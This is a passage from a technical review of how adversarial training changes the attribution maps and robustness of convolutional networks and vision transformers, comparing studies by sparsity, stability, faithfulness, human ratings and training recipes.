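|---|---|---|---|
| Training budget ε | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1/255 |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 89.9 → 79.9 | 90.9 → 80.5 | 96.3 → 70.8 |
| Robust accuracy (%) | 9.5 → 67.7 | 4.8 → 54.3 | 1.6 → 12.2 |
| Gini, input gradient | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Gini, integrated gradients | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.63 → 0.66 |
| ROS, input gradient | 11.03 → 13.12 | 2.33 → 2.55 | 2.74 → 2.88 |
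| ROS, integrated gradients | 7.26 → 9.19 | 4.25 → 4.48 | 5.56 → 5.60 |

The maps became much sparser on the first two data sets, consistent with earlier measurements by Chalasani and colleagues. Integrated gradients gained less, partly because its maps were already sparser. Bhusal and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with VGG-16 and found a smaller gain.

On ImageNette the gain nearly vanished. One reason may be that the budget was about 25 times smaller than on CIFAR-10, and the penalty that should produce sparsity shrinks with the budget. The training also seems to have been unsuccessful, because clean accuracy fell by more than 25 percentage points, a large drop for such a small budget, and the network gained little robustness. The result is therefore weak evidence that the effect fades on larger photographs, which would matter for transformers because researchers usually train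 them on images of this size. A fair test on large photographs would need a network that is clearly robust.

There is a smaller doubt about the CIFAR-10 result. Bhusal and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 54.3 per cent at a budget of 0.1, while Mądry and colleagues report 46 per cent at 8/255, a budget about a third as large. Accuracy should fall as the budget grows, so the attack that Bhusal and colleagues used for testing was probably weaker than its budget suggests.

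Input-side stability improved on all three data sets. Output-side stability got worse in all six comparisons, though by only 9 per cent for the input gradient on CIFAR-10 and by less than 1 per cent for integrated gradients on ImageNette. Some of this decline may come from the measure, which can penalise both steadier class scores and sparser maps. Reporting changes in the maps and scores separately would show whether the maps change more.

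Bhusal and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the network instead of the attribution method. After the first block, they blur every feature map A with a small Gaussian filter $\mathcal G_\sigma$, remix the blurred maps with a learned 1 × 1 convolution, and add the result to the original:

$$A \;\mapsto\; A+\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal G_\sigma(A)\big) .$$

The blur should suppress fine fluctuations that make the gradient change abruptly. Combined with adversarial training, it barely changed sparsity and further improved input-side stability, most clearly on ImageNette. For the input gradient, ROS fell from 13.12 to 11.77 on Fashion-MNIST and from 2.88 to 2.77 on ImageNette, but only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10. All three values were still worse than those of the ordinary networks.

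The results also depended on the filter. On Fashion-MNIST, a median filter gave the best ROS for the input gradient (10.01), but for integrated gradients it gave a worse score than adversarial training alone (11.94 against 9.19). For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 with the Gaussian filter, Bhusal and colleagues report 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another, one above and one below the ordinary network's 4.25. The remedy therefore helps with noise in the input, but it improves output-side stability only slightly and inconsistently.

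### Do the maps reflect the model better?

Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness with ROAD, where higher scores are better. For integrated gradients, adversarial training raised the score from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette. For the input gradient, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 0.13 on ImageNette. On Fashion-MNIST, the scores for both methods fell by 0.01.

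Nourelahi and colleagues showed that removal tests are a problem here because they depend on the network's confidence. Whatever the attribution method, adversarially trained networks did better on deletion, which removes the highest-scored pixels first, and ordinary networks did better on insertion, which restores them first.

The average probability of the predicted answer was 0.89 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the adversarially trained one. Lower probabilities give better deletion scores and worse insertion scores. Across networks, mean confidence and mean deletion score correlated at 0.88. Confidence may affect ROAD less in Bhusal and colleagues' tests, because all versions of a network start from correct answers. But a less confident network may still lose its correct answer sooner, whichever pixels are removed.

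Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by training new networks. They rank the pixels of every image by the size of the input gradient and make two copies of the data set. The first copy keeps only the highest-ranked pixels, up to a given share of the image, and the second keeps the same share of the lowest-ranked. They train a new network on each copy and subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's. If the accuracies are 70 and 60 per cent, the result is +10 points, which means that the highest-ranked pixels were more informative. A random ranking gives zero on average, and a negative result means that the lowest-ranked pixels were more informative.

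They applied the test to simple fully connected networks and to ResNets, using four data sets. The gradients of adversarially trained networks consistently passed. The gradients of ordinary fully connected networks also passed on SVHN, a collection of house numbers, but in other cases the gradients of ordinary networks could fail badly.

Shah and colleagues also built a synthetic image dataset, BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern that carries no information. Input gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

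Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage for the error in the ordinary networks' gradient maps, which mark places where the digit appears in other images. This is only partly a fault in the map, because a network that has to look for digits in both places may well be sensitive to changes in both, and the gradient measures sensitivity. Adversarial training seems to remove the sensitivity where there is no digit, which brings the gradient closer to what people expect from an explanation. The retraining test has a related limit, since it shows which pixels are informative for a new network, not which ones the original network used.

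### What people think of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision to rate input-gradient maps. Each student saw three maps for each of 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without knowing which network had produced them. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

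| Training | Sufficient information | Trust | Chosen as clearest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27 |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58 |

Adversarial training raised the average rating by about one point on both questions, a large improvement, but the average is still only in the middle of the scale. Some students found the adversarial maps sharper but missing parts of the object's structure. Smoothing raised the ratings for sufficiency but barely raised those for trust.

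The study supports the claim that people prefer these maps, a claim that earlier work had based mostly on selected pictures. It does not show that people understand the network better, because the students did not have to use the maps for a task, such as predicting when the network will make a mistake. Higher trust could do harm if the map is tidy but wrong.

### Sensitivity to the budget

Most of these studies compare an ordinary network with one adversarially trained network, so they cannot show how the maps depend on the strength of the attack. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, varied the attack budget ε, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to an image. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 on 2,400 photographs of skin lesions in three classes, including melanoma. A budget of ε =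 4, spread evenly over a 224 × 224-pixel image, shifts each colour value by about 2.6 on the 0–255 scale.

Adversarial training made the gradient maps sharper, and more of the highlighted area fell inside the lesion. Perturbation budgets (ε) between 3 and 5 usually gave the clearest maps, and from about 8 upwards the maps became very noisy. For one photograph, the map at ε = 1 mostly highlighted hairs on the skin, and the highlighting shifted to the lesion as ε increased. Grad-CAM and occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn, gave coherent maps only at particular values of ε. Networks that differed only in the random seed produced visibly different maps.

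Margeloiu and colleagues judged the maps by eye and did not measure their quality. Their observations suggest that each image may have its own best budget, but choosing the budget by the look of the map would be circular. Every budget produces a different network, and a clear map of one network does not explain the decision of another. A comparison with transformers should include networks trained at several budgets and with several seeds.

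An experiment by Margeloiu and colleagues is consistent with the finding of Santos and colleagues about early layers. They froze the first layers of an adversarially trained network and continued ordinary training on the rest. The maps became less noisy than those of the fully adversarially trained network, and in one version accuracy rose by 3 per cent. Robust early layers may therefore be enough to produce clear maps.

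### Seven effects to look for in transformers

The experiments support seven separate claims, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Effect | Result of adversarial training | Evidence in convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Maps concentrate on fewer pixels | Strong on small images; almost untested on large photographs with a clearly robust network |
| Input-side stability | Maps change less under noise | Moderate: consistent on three data sets, but from one study |
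| Output-side stability | Maps change slightly more relative to the scores | Weak: small differences, partly explicable by the measure |
| Agreement between models | Maps become more similar, even across architectures | Moderate: 36 models from one group; does not hold for Grad-CAM across architectures |
| Object focus | More attribution on the object | Strong for the input gradient, mixed for Grad-CAM; actual reliance on the background is in dispute |
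| Faithfulness | Gradients rank informative pixels higher | Moderate: good evidence from retraining and synthetic images, mixed evidence from removal tests |
| Human ratings | People find the maps more informative and trust them more | Moderate for preference; no evidence of better understanding |

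## Training experiments on whether transformers become robust

The effects of adversarial training on attribution maps can hardly carry over to transformers unless the training makes transformers robust. Croce and Hein (2022) recount in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* that early studies disagreed about how transformers and ResNets compare under attack. Some found ordinary vision transformers more robust than ResNets to small changes across the whole image, while others found them more vulnerable to adversarial patches, which are small squares whose pixels the attacker can set freely.

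Bai, Mei and colleagues argued in *Are Transformers More Robust than CNNs?* (2021) that unequal training explained much of this. With similar augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and flips), the two kinds of network resisted adversarial patches about equally well. After adversarial training at ε = 4/255, a ResNet with GELUs instead of ReLUs was as robust as DeiT.

### Five networks at the same budget

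Croce and Hein compared five networks of similar size, all adversarially trained on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. DeiT-S is a small plain vision transformer. XCiT-S computes attention between feature channels instead of patches and adds convolutions that connect neighbouring patches. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network with several design features borrowed from transformers, and the modified ResNet-50 has only some of those features. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 images that each network classified correctly.

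| Network | No attack | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | ℓ2 attack, length 2 | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68.2 | 36.7 | 15.6 | 14.5 |
| DeiT-S | 66.4 | 35.6 | 40.1 | 21.4 |
| XCiT-S | 72.8 | 41.7 | 45.3 | 18.7 |
| ResNet-50, modified | 69.9 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 17.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 70.7 | 46.2 | 30.6 | 21.9 |

Adversarial training makes the plain transformer more robust. Under the patch attack, an ordinary DeiT-S classified none of the images correctly, while the adversarially trained one classified 21.4 per cent correctly, even though its training had not included such patches.

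Each figure comes from 1,000 images and has a margin of error of about three points, so DeiT-S and ResNet-50 are about equal under the ℓ∞ attack. Their order also depends on the training. *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit with its own benchmark, reports that ViT-S/16, a plain transformer of similar size, was 4.3 points more robust than ResNet-50 at the same budget. ConvNeXt-T's lead over ResNet-50 is harder to explain by training, because Croce and Hein retrained ResNet-50 with nearly the same settings and again got 36.7 per cent.

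The networks differed most under the ℓ2 attack, which was not used to train any of them. DeiT-S withstood it far better than ResNet-50. The attack limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to 2, which is enough to change four colour values across their full range, or all 150,528 values by about 1.3 steps out of 255.

This difference may matter for the sparsity of attribution maps, because to first order the effect of an ℓ∞ attack depends on the gradient's ℓ1 norm, and that of an ℓ2 attack on its ℓ2 norm. The gradients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) both have an ℓ1 norm of 1, but their ℓ2 norms are 1 and ½. If two networks are equally robust to ℓ∞ attacks, the one with the more evenly spread gradient should therefore resist ℓ2 attacks better. By this reasoning, a robust DeiT-S has less sparse gradients than a robust ResNet-50. However, Croce and Hein did not measure sparsity, and the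 estimate ignores curvature. Even if the estimate is right, adversarial training may have made DeiT-S's gradients sparser than before.

### The effect of patch input

Croce and Hein changed ResNet-50 step by step into ConvNeXt-T to find out which design features matter. They adversarially trained each version for only 16 epochs (passes through the training images) with a single-step attack, so the scores are lower than in the full comparison. In the table, "patch input" means that the first layer reads non-overlapping squares, as a vision transformer does. Depth-wise convolutions filter each feature map separately.

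| Version | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| GELU | 61.8 | 29.6 | 13.6 |
| Patch input | 61.4 | 27.4 | 35.4 |
| Patch input and GELU | 64.4 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| Patch input, GELU and depth-wise convolutions | 64.6 | 35.0 | 38.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 65.2 | 37.9 | 29.5 |

Patch input alone raised accuracy under the ℓ2 attack by 18.7 points, about three quarters of the gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 in the full comparison. It did not improve ℓ∞ robustness by itself, but together with GELUs it added about five points. A convolutional network can therefore gain much of the transformer's advantage without attention.

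Croce and Hein suspect that patch input works by reducing the number of input dimensions that interact. A change of at most ε in each of d values can have a length of up to ε√d, so a limit on each value and a limit on total length are closer together when d is small. Training against attacks under one limit should then also help against attacks under the other. This is a conjecture that they did not test separately.

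Patch input does not guarantee robustness to the ℓ2 attack, since ConvNeXt-T also uses patch input. While building ConvNeXt-T step by step, Croce and Hein introduced an inverted bottleneck, which widens the features inside a block instead of narrowing them, and the score fell from 39.3 to 28.9. The score later recovered to 36.7, but fell to 29.5 when they added Layer Scale, a set of learned factors that multiply each block's output.

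In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced patch input with a convolutional stem, a short series of convolutions before the main network. Networks with this stem resisted unseen ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks better than those with patch input. Because the stem's input regions also overlap, overlap cannot be the whole reason for the original ResNet's weakness, and something else about its first layers must contribute.

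### Larger models and better recipes

Robust accuracy on ImageNet has risen considerably since 2022. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard with a collection of downloadable models. They test the models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. At ε = 4/255, the best ImageNet model in the collection is a Swin-L with 59.68 per cent robust accuracy. The collection's newest ImageNet entry dates from September 2024, and the full leaderboard includes some models that the collection does not.

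Two studies in the collection trained both transformers and convolutional networks, so they allow a fairer comparison than the overall ranking. They are by Singh and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues (*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, 2023). All four networks from Singh and colleagues have a convolutional stem.

| Study | Transformer | Robust accuracy (%) | Convolutional network | Robust accuracy (%) |
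|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Swin-L | 59.56 | ConvNeXt-L | 58.48 |
| Liu and colleagues | Swin-B | 56.16 | ConvNeXt-B | 55.82 |
| Singh and colleagues | ViT-B | 54.66 | ConvNeXt-B | 56.14 |
| Singh and colleagues | ViT-S | 48.08 | ConvNeXt-T | 49.46 |

The gaps are at most 1.5 points, and neither kind of network always scores higher. Differences in training matter far more. Swin-B, for example, scores 56.16 per cent in the study by Liu and colleagues but 38.30 per cent in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), a difference of almost 18 points.

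The top of the ranking also contains fewer independent results than models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) started from the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models of February 2025 but excluded seven because they were too closely related to the ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L already in the study. Three of the seven were built directly on those two networks' weights.

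The top-ranked CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is a convolutional network, WideResNet-94-16, with 73.71 per cent robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. The best transformer-like model in the downloadable collection, XCiT-L12, has 57.58 per cent. This gap is weak evidence about architecture, because the WideResNet also trained on 300 million synthetic images.

*Towards Robust Vision Transformers*, presented at CVPR 2026, proposes a two-stage form of adversarial training designed for transformers. It reports that the method improves robustness and generalisation on several vision transformers and works with different kinds of adversarial training. The method is based on an analysis of how information flows through the model, which identified skip connections as a major vulnerability to attack. Rollout gives every skip connection the same fixed weight, so it cannot detect any change in how much information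 these connections carry.

In the analysis, the early layers of adversarially trained transformers also relied more on global than on local relations between patches. According to the paper, this suggests that these transformers may not combine well with the local structure of convolutional networks. The ImageNet results make a general incompatibility unlikely, since XCiT-S, which includes convolutions, was more robust than DeiT-S, and the ViT-B of Singh and colleagues reached 54.66 per cent with a convolutional stem. But local structure could still be a disadvantage in some layers or under some training schemes.

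### A theory for a simplified transformer

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that a very simple transformer can become robust. They show under what conditions it can fit its training data almost perfectly, even under attack, and still classify new attacked images correctly. Statisticians call this benign overfitting.

The model has one attention layer, followed by a fixed vector $w_O$ that turns the result into a score:

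$$f(X)=\frac1M\sum_{l=1}^{M}\mathrm{softmax}\big(x_l^\top W_QW_K^\top X^\top\big)\,X\,W_V\,w_O .$$

The rows of X are the M patches $x_1,\dots,x_M$, and the three matrices W produce queries, keys and values. The model has no skip connections, layer normalisation or class token. In each artificial image, one patch contains one of two signal vectors, which determines the class. The two vectors are orthogonal and have length ‖μ‖. All other patches contain random noise orthogonal to both. An attacker may change each patch by a Euclidean distance of up to τ.

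The outcome depends on how this budget compares with the signal. If τ is below roughly ‖μ‖/log $d_h$, where $d_h$ is the length of a query, training proceeds much as it would without an attack, and the model learns to attend to the signal. It becomes robust if N·SNR² is above some constant, where N is the number of training images and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, ‖μ‖ divided by the typical length of a noise patch.

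With a larger budget, up to about the size of the signal, the attack cancels the updates that would teach the model to attend to the signal. The attention weights stay close to their starting value of 1/M, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still become robust, but it needs a larger N·SNR² and M times as many training steps. Once the budget τ reaches the signal's size ‖μ‖, the attacker can erase the signal completely, and every classifier gets at least a quarter of attacked images wrong.

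Below that limit, the share of attacked test images that the model gets wrong is at most

$$\exp\!\big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\,(1-\tau/\|\mu\|)^2\big),$$

where d is the number of values in a patch and C is a constant. Suppose the bound without an attack is e⁻¹², or about six errors per million images. A budget of half the signal's length divides the exponent by four, which raises the bound to e⁻³, or about 5 per cent.

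The medium budget has a consequence for attribution maps that follows directly from the formula. If all attention weights equal 1/M, the model reduces to

$$f(X)=\frac1M\sum_i x_i^\top v,\qquad v=W_Vw_O ,$$

so the gradient is v/M at every patch. Raw attention, rollout and the input gradient would all fail to single out the signal patch, even though the model is robust and bases its decision on that patch. Gradient times input would still find it, because $x_i^\top v$ is large there. In this model, then, whether adversarial training produces an informative map depends on both the budget and the attribution formula.

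It is doubtful how far this theorem applies to real transformers. It requires d, the number of values in each patch, to be at least of the order of $N^2d_h/\epsilon^2$, where N is the number of training images, $d_h$ is the length of the queries and ϵ is the target training loss. Zhang and colleagues experimented on artificial images, with up to 22 training images, queries of length 128 and a target of 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the condition for 22 images is about 620 million values per patch, but the patches in the experiments had 1,024. The experiments still showed the predicted boundary between success and failure, as did tests on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits) and other image collections. This suggests that the pattern holds beyond the conditions of the proof, but the proof does not explain why.

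The theorem also assumes that training starts with random weights and nearly uniform attention. In practice, adversarial training often starts from a transformer already trained on ordinary images. Its attention is no longer uniform, so the theorem does not imply that adversarial training would flatten it.

### What transformers need in training

A plain vision transformer has little built-in spatial structure, so it is usually harder to train than a convolutional network, especially on small image datasets.

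Pre-training, which means training the model on another task or data set first, can help. *S2O* (2026), which adds a new term to adversarial training, started with ViT-B and DeiT-S models pre-trained to classify ImageNet photographs, then trained them adversarially for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 or Imagenette. As a precaution, the researchers also used gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradients used to update the weights. For the small CIFAR-10 images, they reduced the patch size from 16 × 16 to 4 × 4 pixels, which changes the grid of any patch-based attribution map.

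The evidence is less clear on whether adversarial training needs strong augmentation. Ordinary training of vision transformers relies on it to make up for some of the missing data. Croce and Hein cite a finding by Debenedetti (2022) that adversarial training does not need it. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), by Debenedetti and colleagues, reports 47.60 per cent on ImageNet for its largest model, XCiT-L12. But the newer ViT-B/16 and Swin-L models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used strong augmentation in training.

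Warm-up means starting with very small weight updates and gradually making them larger. Large early updates can disrupt a transformer's training. In their longer runs, Croce and Hein increased the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, over the first ten epochs.

None of these techniques is exclusive to transformers. Croce and Hein also used warm-up and pre-trained weights for convolutional networks, and Singh and colleagues propose one training scheme for both architectures. But a ResNet can do reasonably well without these techniques, so many robust ResNets were trained with simpler recipes.

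### Why the recipes confound comparisons of maps

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, the robust ResNet-101 was trained relatively briefly with SGD, while ViT-B/16, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L were trained for 300 epochs with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and with stronger augmentation. If the attribution maps of ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101 differed, the cause could be attention, the optimiser, the augmentation or the training length. The optimiser alone could matter a good deal, since Santos and colleagues found only limited agreement between the maps of convolutional networks trained with SGD and those trained with Adam.

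Different architectures may even need different attacks during training. Croce and Hein found that their modified ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T showed catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist a single-step attack but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. They prevented this by using up to three attack steps for the modified ResNet-50 and up to two for ConvNeXt-T. Two networks trained with the same ε may therefore have trained against attacks of different strength.

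Researchers can avoid much of the confusion by training each architecture with and without attacks, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the changes. Suppose adversarial training raises the Gini index of the attribution maps from 0.50 to 0.65 in a ResNet and from 0.35 to 0.50 in a transformer. Both gain 0.15, but comparing only the two robust models would suggest that the effect had not carried over to the transformer.

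Even with this design, adversarial training may interact with the rest of the training recipe. For example, a pre-trained transformer might keep much of its original attention through a short adversarial training but lose it in a longer one. Varying the starting weights and the number of epochs would reveal this interaction.

Published ordinary and robust models rarely differ only in adversarial training. Croce and Hein took their ordinary DeiT-S from a public software library and their robust one from Bai and colleagues, so the two may differ in other ways too. Any differences between the attention maps they compared for these models may therefore not come from adversarial training alone.

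## Inspection of adversarially trained transformers

Few studies have looked inside adversarially trained transformers. They examined attention, input gradients or internal features, and several of their main findings rest on example pictures instead of measurements. None set out to test all the effects known from convolutional networks, so most of the evidence on those effects is indirect.

### Attention in the last layer

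Croce and Hein mapped the class token's attention in the last layer of DeiT-S separately for each of the six heads. In the ordinary model, most of the maps highlight only a few patches and look much alike. In the model adversarially trained at ε = 4/255, the heads focus on the object, each on a different part. XCiT-S showed the same change. The robust models' maps resemble those of models trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels.

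Adversarial training makes the gradient maps of convolutional networks sparser. A transformer's attribution maps can also become sparser even when its attention becomes less sparse, because attention weights and gradients measure different things. Suppose a head gives four patches a weight of 0.25 each, and only the first patch's value vector affects the class score. The attention map has a Gini index of 0, but multiplying each weight by its gradient leaves one nonzero score, which gives an index of 0.75.

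The pictures show that the attention of the robust DeiT-S is far from uniform. In Zhang and colleagues' theoretical analysis of a simplified transformer, by contrast, a medium budget leaves the attention weights uniform, which would make attention maps useless.

Rollout would miss much of the change that Croce and Hein describe, because it averages the heads before multiplying the attention matrices across layers. One head that attends only to a dog's ear and another that attends only to its paw have the same average as two heads that each divide their attention equally between ear and paw. A comparison of ordinary and robust transformers should therefore keep the heads separate.

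XCiT computes most of its attention between feature channels, so those layers have no attention weights between patches. Croce and Hein instead mapped the length of each patch's key vector in the last such layer. In the ordinary model, these maps highlight meaningful features but also highly activated patches at random positions. The robust model's maps lack these stray patches, and its heads highlight complementary details. Each head highlights similar features across three photographs with dogs.

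The stray patches resemble the high-norm tokens that Darcet and colleagues found in other transformers. If both have the same cause, adversarial training could clean up an attention map simply by removing these artefacts. However, a patch with a long key vector need not have a long token vector, and Croce and Hein did not compare the tokens.

All these attention findings come from attention maps of a few photographs, and the two DeiT-S models came from different sources. *Towards Robust Vision Transformers* likewise reports that class-attention maps of adversarially trained transformers highlight parts of objects, but its abstract does not state whether this was measured. One could test the claim by measuring the share of each head's attention that falls within the object's outline and the average correlation between heads.

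### Input gradients in Swin

The best measurements are in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024), which studied Swin rather than a plain vision transformer. The paper computed the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. According to the first-order theory, adversarial training should penalise this norm.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
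|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3,013 | 57 |
| Swin-B | 3,892 | 37 |
| Swin-L | 2,408 | 34 |

The norm fell by a factor of about 50 in the convolutional network, 100 in Swin-B and 70 in Swin-L. The effect therefore occurs in transformers too, but these figures do not show that it is stronger there, because the training recipes differed. In the robust Swin-B, the average norm was 11 for images that withstood a ten-step PGD attack and 76 for images that did not.

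Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured where the gradients are large by comparing the standard gradient map with a map of the edges in the photograph. To make the edge map, they added the squares of the horizontal and vertical changes in brightness at each pixel. They then correlated the logarithms of the two maps.

The average correlation over 10,000 images was −0.45 in the ordinary Swin-B, so the gradient was larger in flat areas than at edges. In the adversarially trained Swin-B, it was +0.56. The standard deviation across images was about 0.15, so the two models' correlations hardly overlap. The adversarial training started from an ordinary pre-trained Swin-B, so these two models are more closely matched than the two DeiT-S models.

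This is good evidence that adversarial training makes a transformer's gradients look more like the image, but weaker evidence that the gradients focus on the object, because the edge map also includes background edges. An edge filter applied directly to the photograph would correlate perfectly with the edge map, even though its output doesn't depend on the model.

### A test of the gradient penalty

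Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tested whether the gradient penalty from the first-order theory works in a transformer, whose gradients may change too quickly for the estimate to hold. They trained Swin-B on unaltered images with the objective

$$0.8\,L(x)+1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_xL(x)\|_1 ,$$

where ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225 is the standard deviation used to rescale the pixel values. The model reached a robust accuracy of 51.6 per cent, compared with 56.1 per cent for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. Its gradient maps had the same correlation with edges as those of the adversarially trained model, +0.56.

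The penalty therefore reproduces most of the robustness and the resemblance to edges without any attacks during training. This supports the first-order account for Swin, at least once training has made the gradients small, but it does not show that the gradients of an ordinary transformer vary slowly.

The penalty seems to depend on smooth activation functions to work. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with it, robust accuracy was 6.8 per cent with ReLUs and 30.0 per cent with GELUs. Adversarial training gave 31.6 per cent with ReLUs and 32.6 per cent with GELUs. The penalty is therefore a better substitute for adversarial training in networks with smooth activations, which most transformers have, than in the ReLU networks for which researchers proved much of the theory.

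In another experiment, the researchers trained a transformer so that the gradient of a class score pointed in the direction of the edge map, without limiting the gradient's size. Robust accuracy rose from zero to 35.0 per cent, so the resemblance to edges can itself make a model more robust. But the model was much less robust than after adversarial training, even though its gradient's correlation with edges was higher, at +0.61. A clearer edge pattern is therefore not a reliable sign of a more robust transformer.

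### The missing sparsity measurement

The smaller gradient norms in Swin do not mean that its maps are sparser, because shrinking every entry equally leaves the Gini index unchanged.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues call adversarially trained gradients sparser than those of the penalty-trained model, which is also robust. In 1,000 images, the adversarially trained Swin had more gradient values close to zero, almost all in the green channel. This would barely affect the usual map, which keeps only the largest of a pixel's three derivatives. A pixel with derivatives of 0.3 for red, 0 for green and 0.2 for blue scores 0.3, and would still score 0.3 if the green derivative were 0.1.

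It is therefore still unclear whether adversarial training makes a transformer's gradient maps sparser than ordinary training does. Computing the Gini index for existing pairs of models would take little work.

### Gradients in a plain vision transformer

The evidence for the plain design comes from Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), who trained vision transformers from scratch on CIFAR-10 in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* To test for perceptually aligned gradients, they changed an image step by step to raise the score of another class, allowing changes large enough to see. The gradients count as aligned if features of that class appear, such as the shape of a horse.

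The changes were not meaningful in the ordinary transformer and were more meaningful in the adversarially trained ones. Ganz and colleagues judged this by eye, and point out that no quantitative measure of the property exists. The test also follows the gradient over many steps, so it does not show how clear a single gradient map of the original photograph would be.

The gradients were less clearly aligned than with the paper's own method, which trains them to match gradients derived from a diffusion model (a type of image generator). Poor training could be the reason. After adversarial training at ε = 8/255, the transformer correctly classified 62.2 per cent of clean images and 24.6 per cent of attacked ones, while ResNet-18 reached 82.5 and 37.6 per cent.

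*CLIPAG* (2023) reports perceptually aligned gradients in an adversarially trained version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's image encoder can be a convolutional network or a transformer, so the result supports the claim about transformers only when the encoder is a transformer.

The norm that limits the attack may also affect the maps. Nielsen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that networks trained against ℓ2 attacks were better at emphasising important features, while those trained against ℓ∞ attacks were better at identifying unimportant ones. The robust Swin and DeiT-S models were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, so their maps may not be typical of other adversarially trained transformers.

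### Where a small patch does the most damage

Croce and Hein also made maps without an attribution formula. At each of the 196 positions on the transformer's grid, they placed an adversarial patch of 16 × 16 pixels and optimised its content for 100 steps to maximise the loss. The resulting losses form a map of where the model is most vulnerable. They repeated this at 169 positions where the patch covered a quarter of each of four neighbouring cells.

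For the robust DeiT-S, XCiT-S and ResNet-50, the loss was highest on features that characterise the class, so their maps traced the object, unlike those of the ordinary networks. This evidence is valuable because the test needs no assumptions about attention or normalisation and works on both convolutional networks and transformers. However, Croce and Hein again show only examples, and they scale the colours separately for each network. The maps also show where an attacker can do the most damage, which may differ from the areas that supported the original prediction.

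In the ordinary DeiT-S, patches aligned with the grid raised the loss much more than patches that crossed cell borders. The robust DeiT-S did not show this pattern. Under full attacks on 1,000 images, it classified 24.7 per cent correctly with aligned patches and 22.5 per cent with the others.

This fits the prediction that adversarial training should weaken the grid pattern in a vision transformer's gradients. Croce and Hein found such a grid in adversarial changes computed for the ordinary DeiT-S, and a fainter one for XCiT-S, which also uses convolutions. They did not publish the same pictures for the robust models, so they leave the prediction untested.

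### The first layers of robust CLIP models

In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined where adversarial training changes a transformer. They compared CLIP with FARE and TeCoA, two versions of CLIP produced by adversarial fine-tuning, which is adversarial training that starts from an already trained model. Because both robust models started as copies of CLIP, their differences from it are easier to attribute to adversarial training, although further training on ordinary images could also have caused some of them.

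Nie and colleagues first compared the features of all layers with centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two layers treat the same images as similar. The first block of the robust models hardly resembled any layer of ordinary CLIP. Early blocks of ordinary CLIP were more like the third to sixth blocks of the robust models. They conclude that the robust models extract edges and textures in later blocks.

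They then replaced parts of ordinary CLIP with the corresponding parts of FARE, starting at the input. On Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, this had a large effect on robust accuracy at ε = 4/255:

| Parts taken from FARE | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Patch embedding | 55.0 |
| Patch embedding and first attention module | 80.7 |

Replacing further layers added little, and on Flowers102, a dataset not used in FARE's training, it gradually lowered both clean and robust accuracy. The robustness therefore comes largely from the first two steps of the network. This agrees with Santos and colleagues' finding that adversarial training mainly affects the early layers of convolutional networks.

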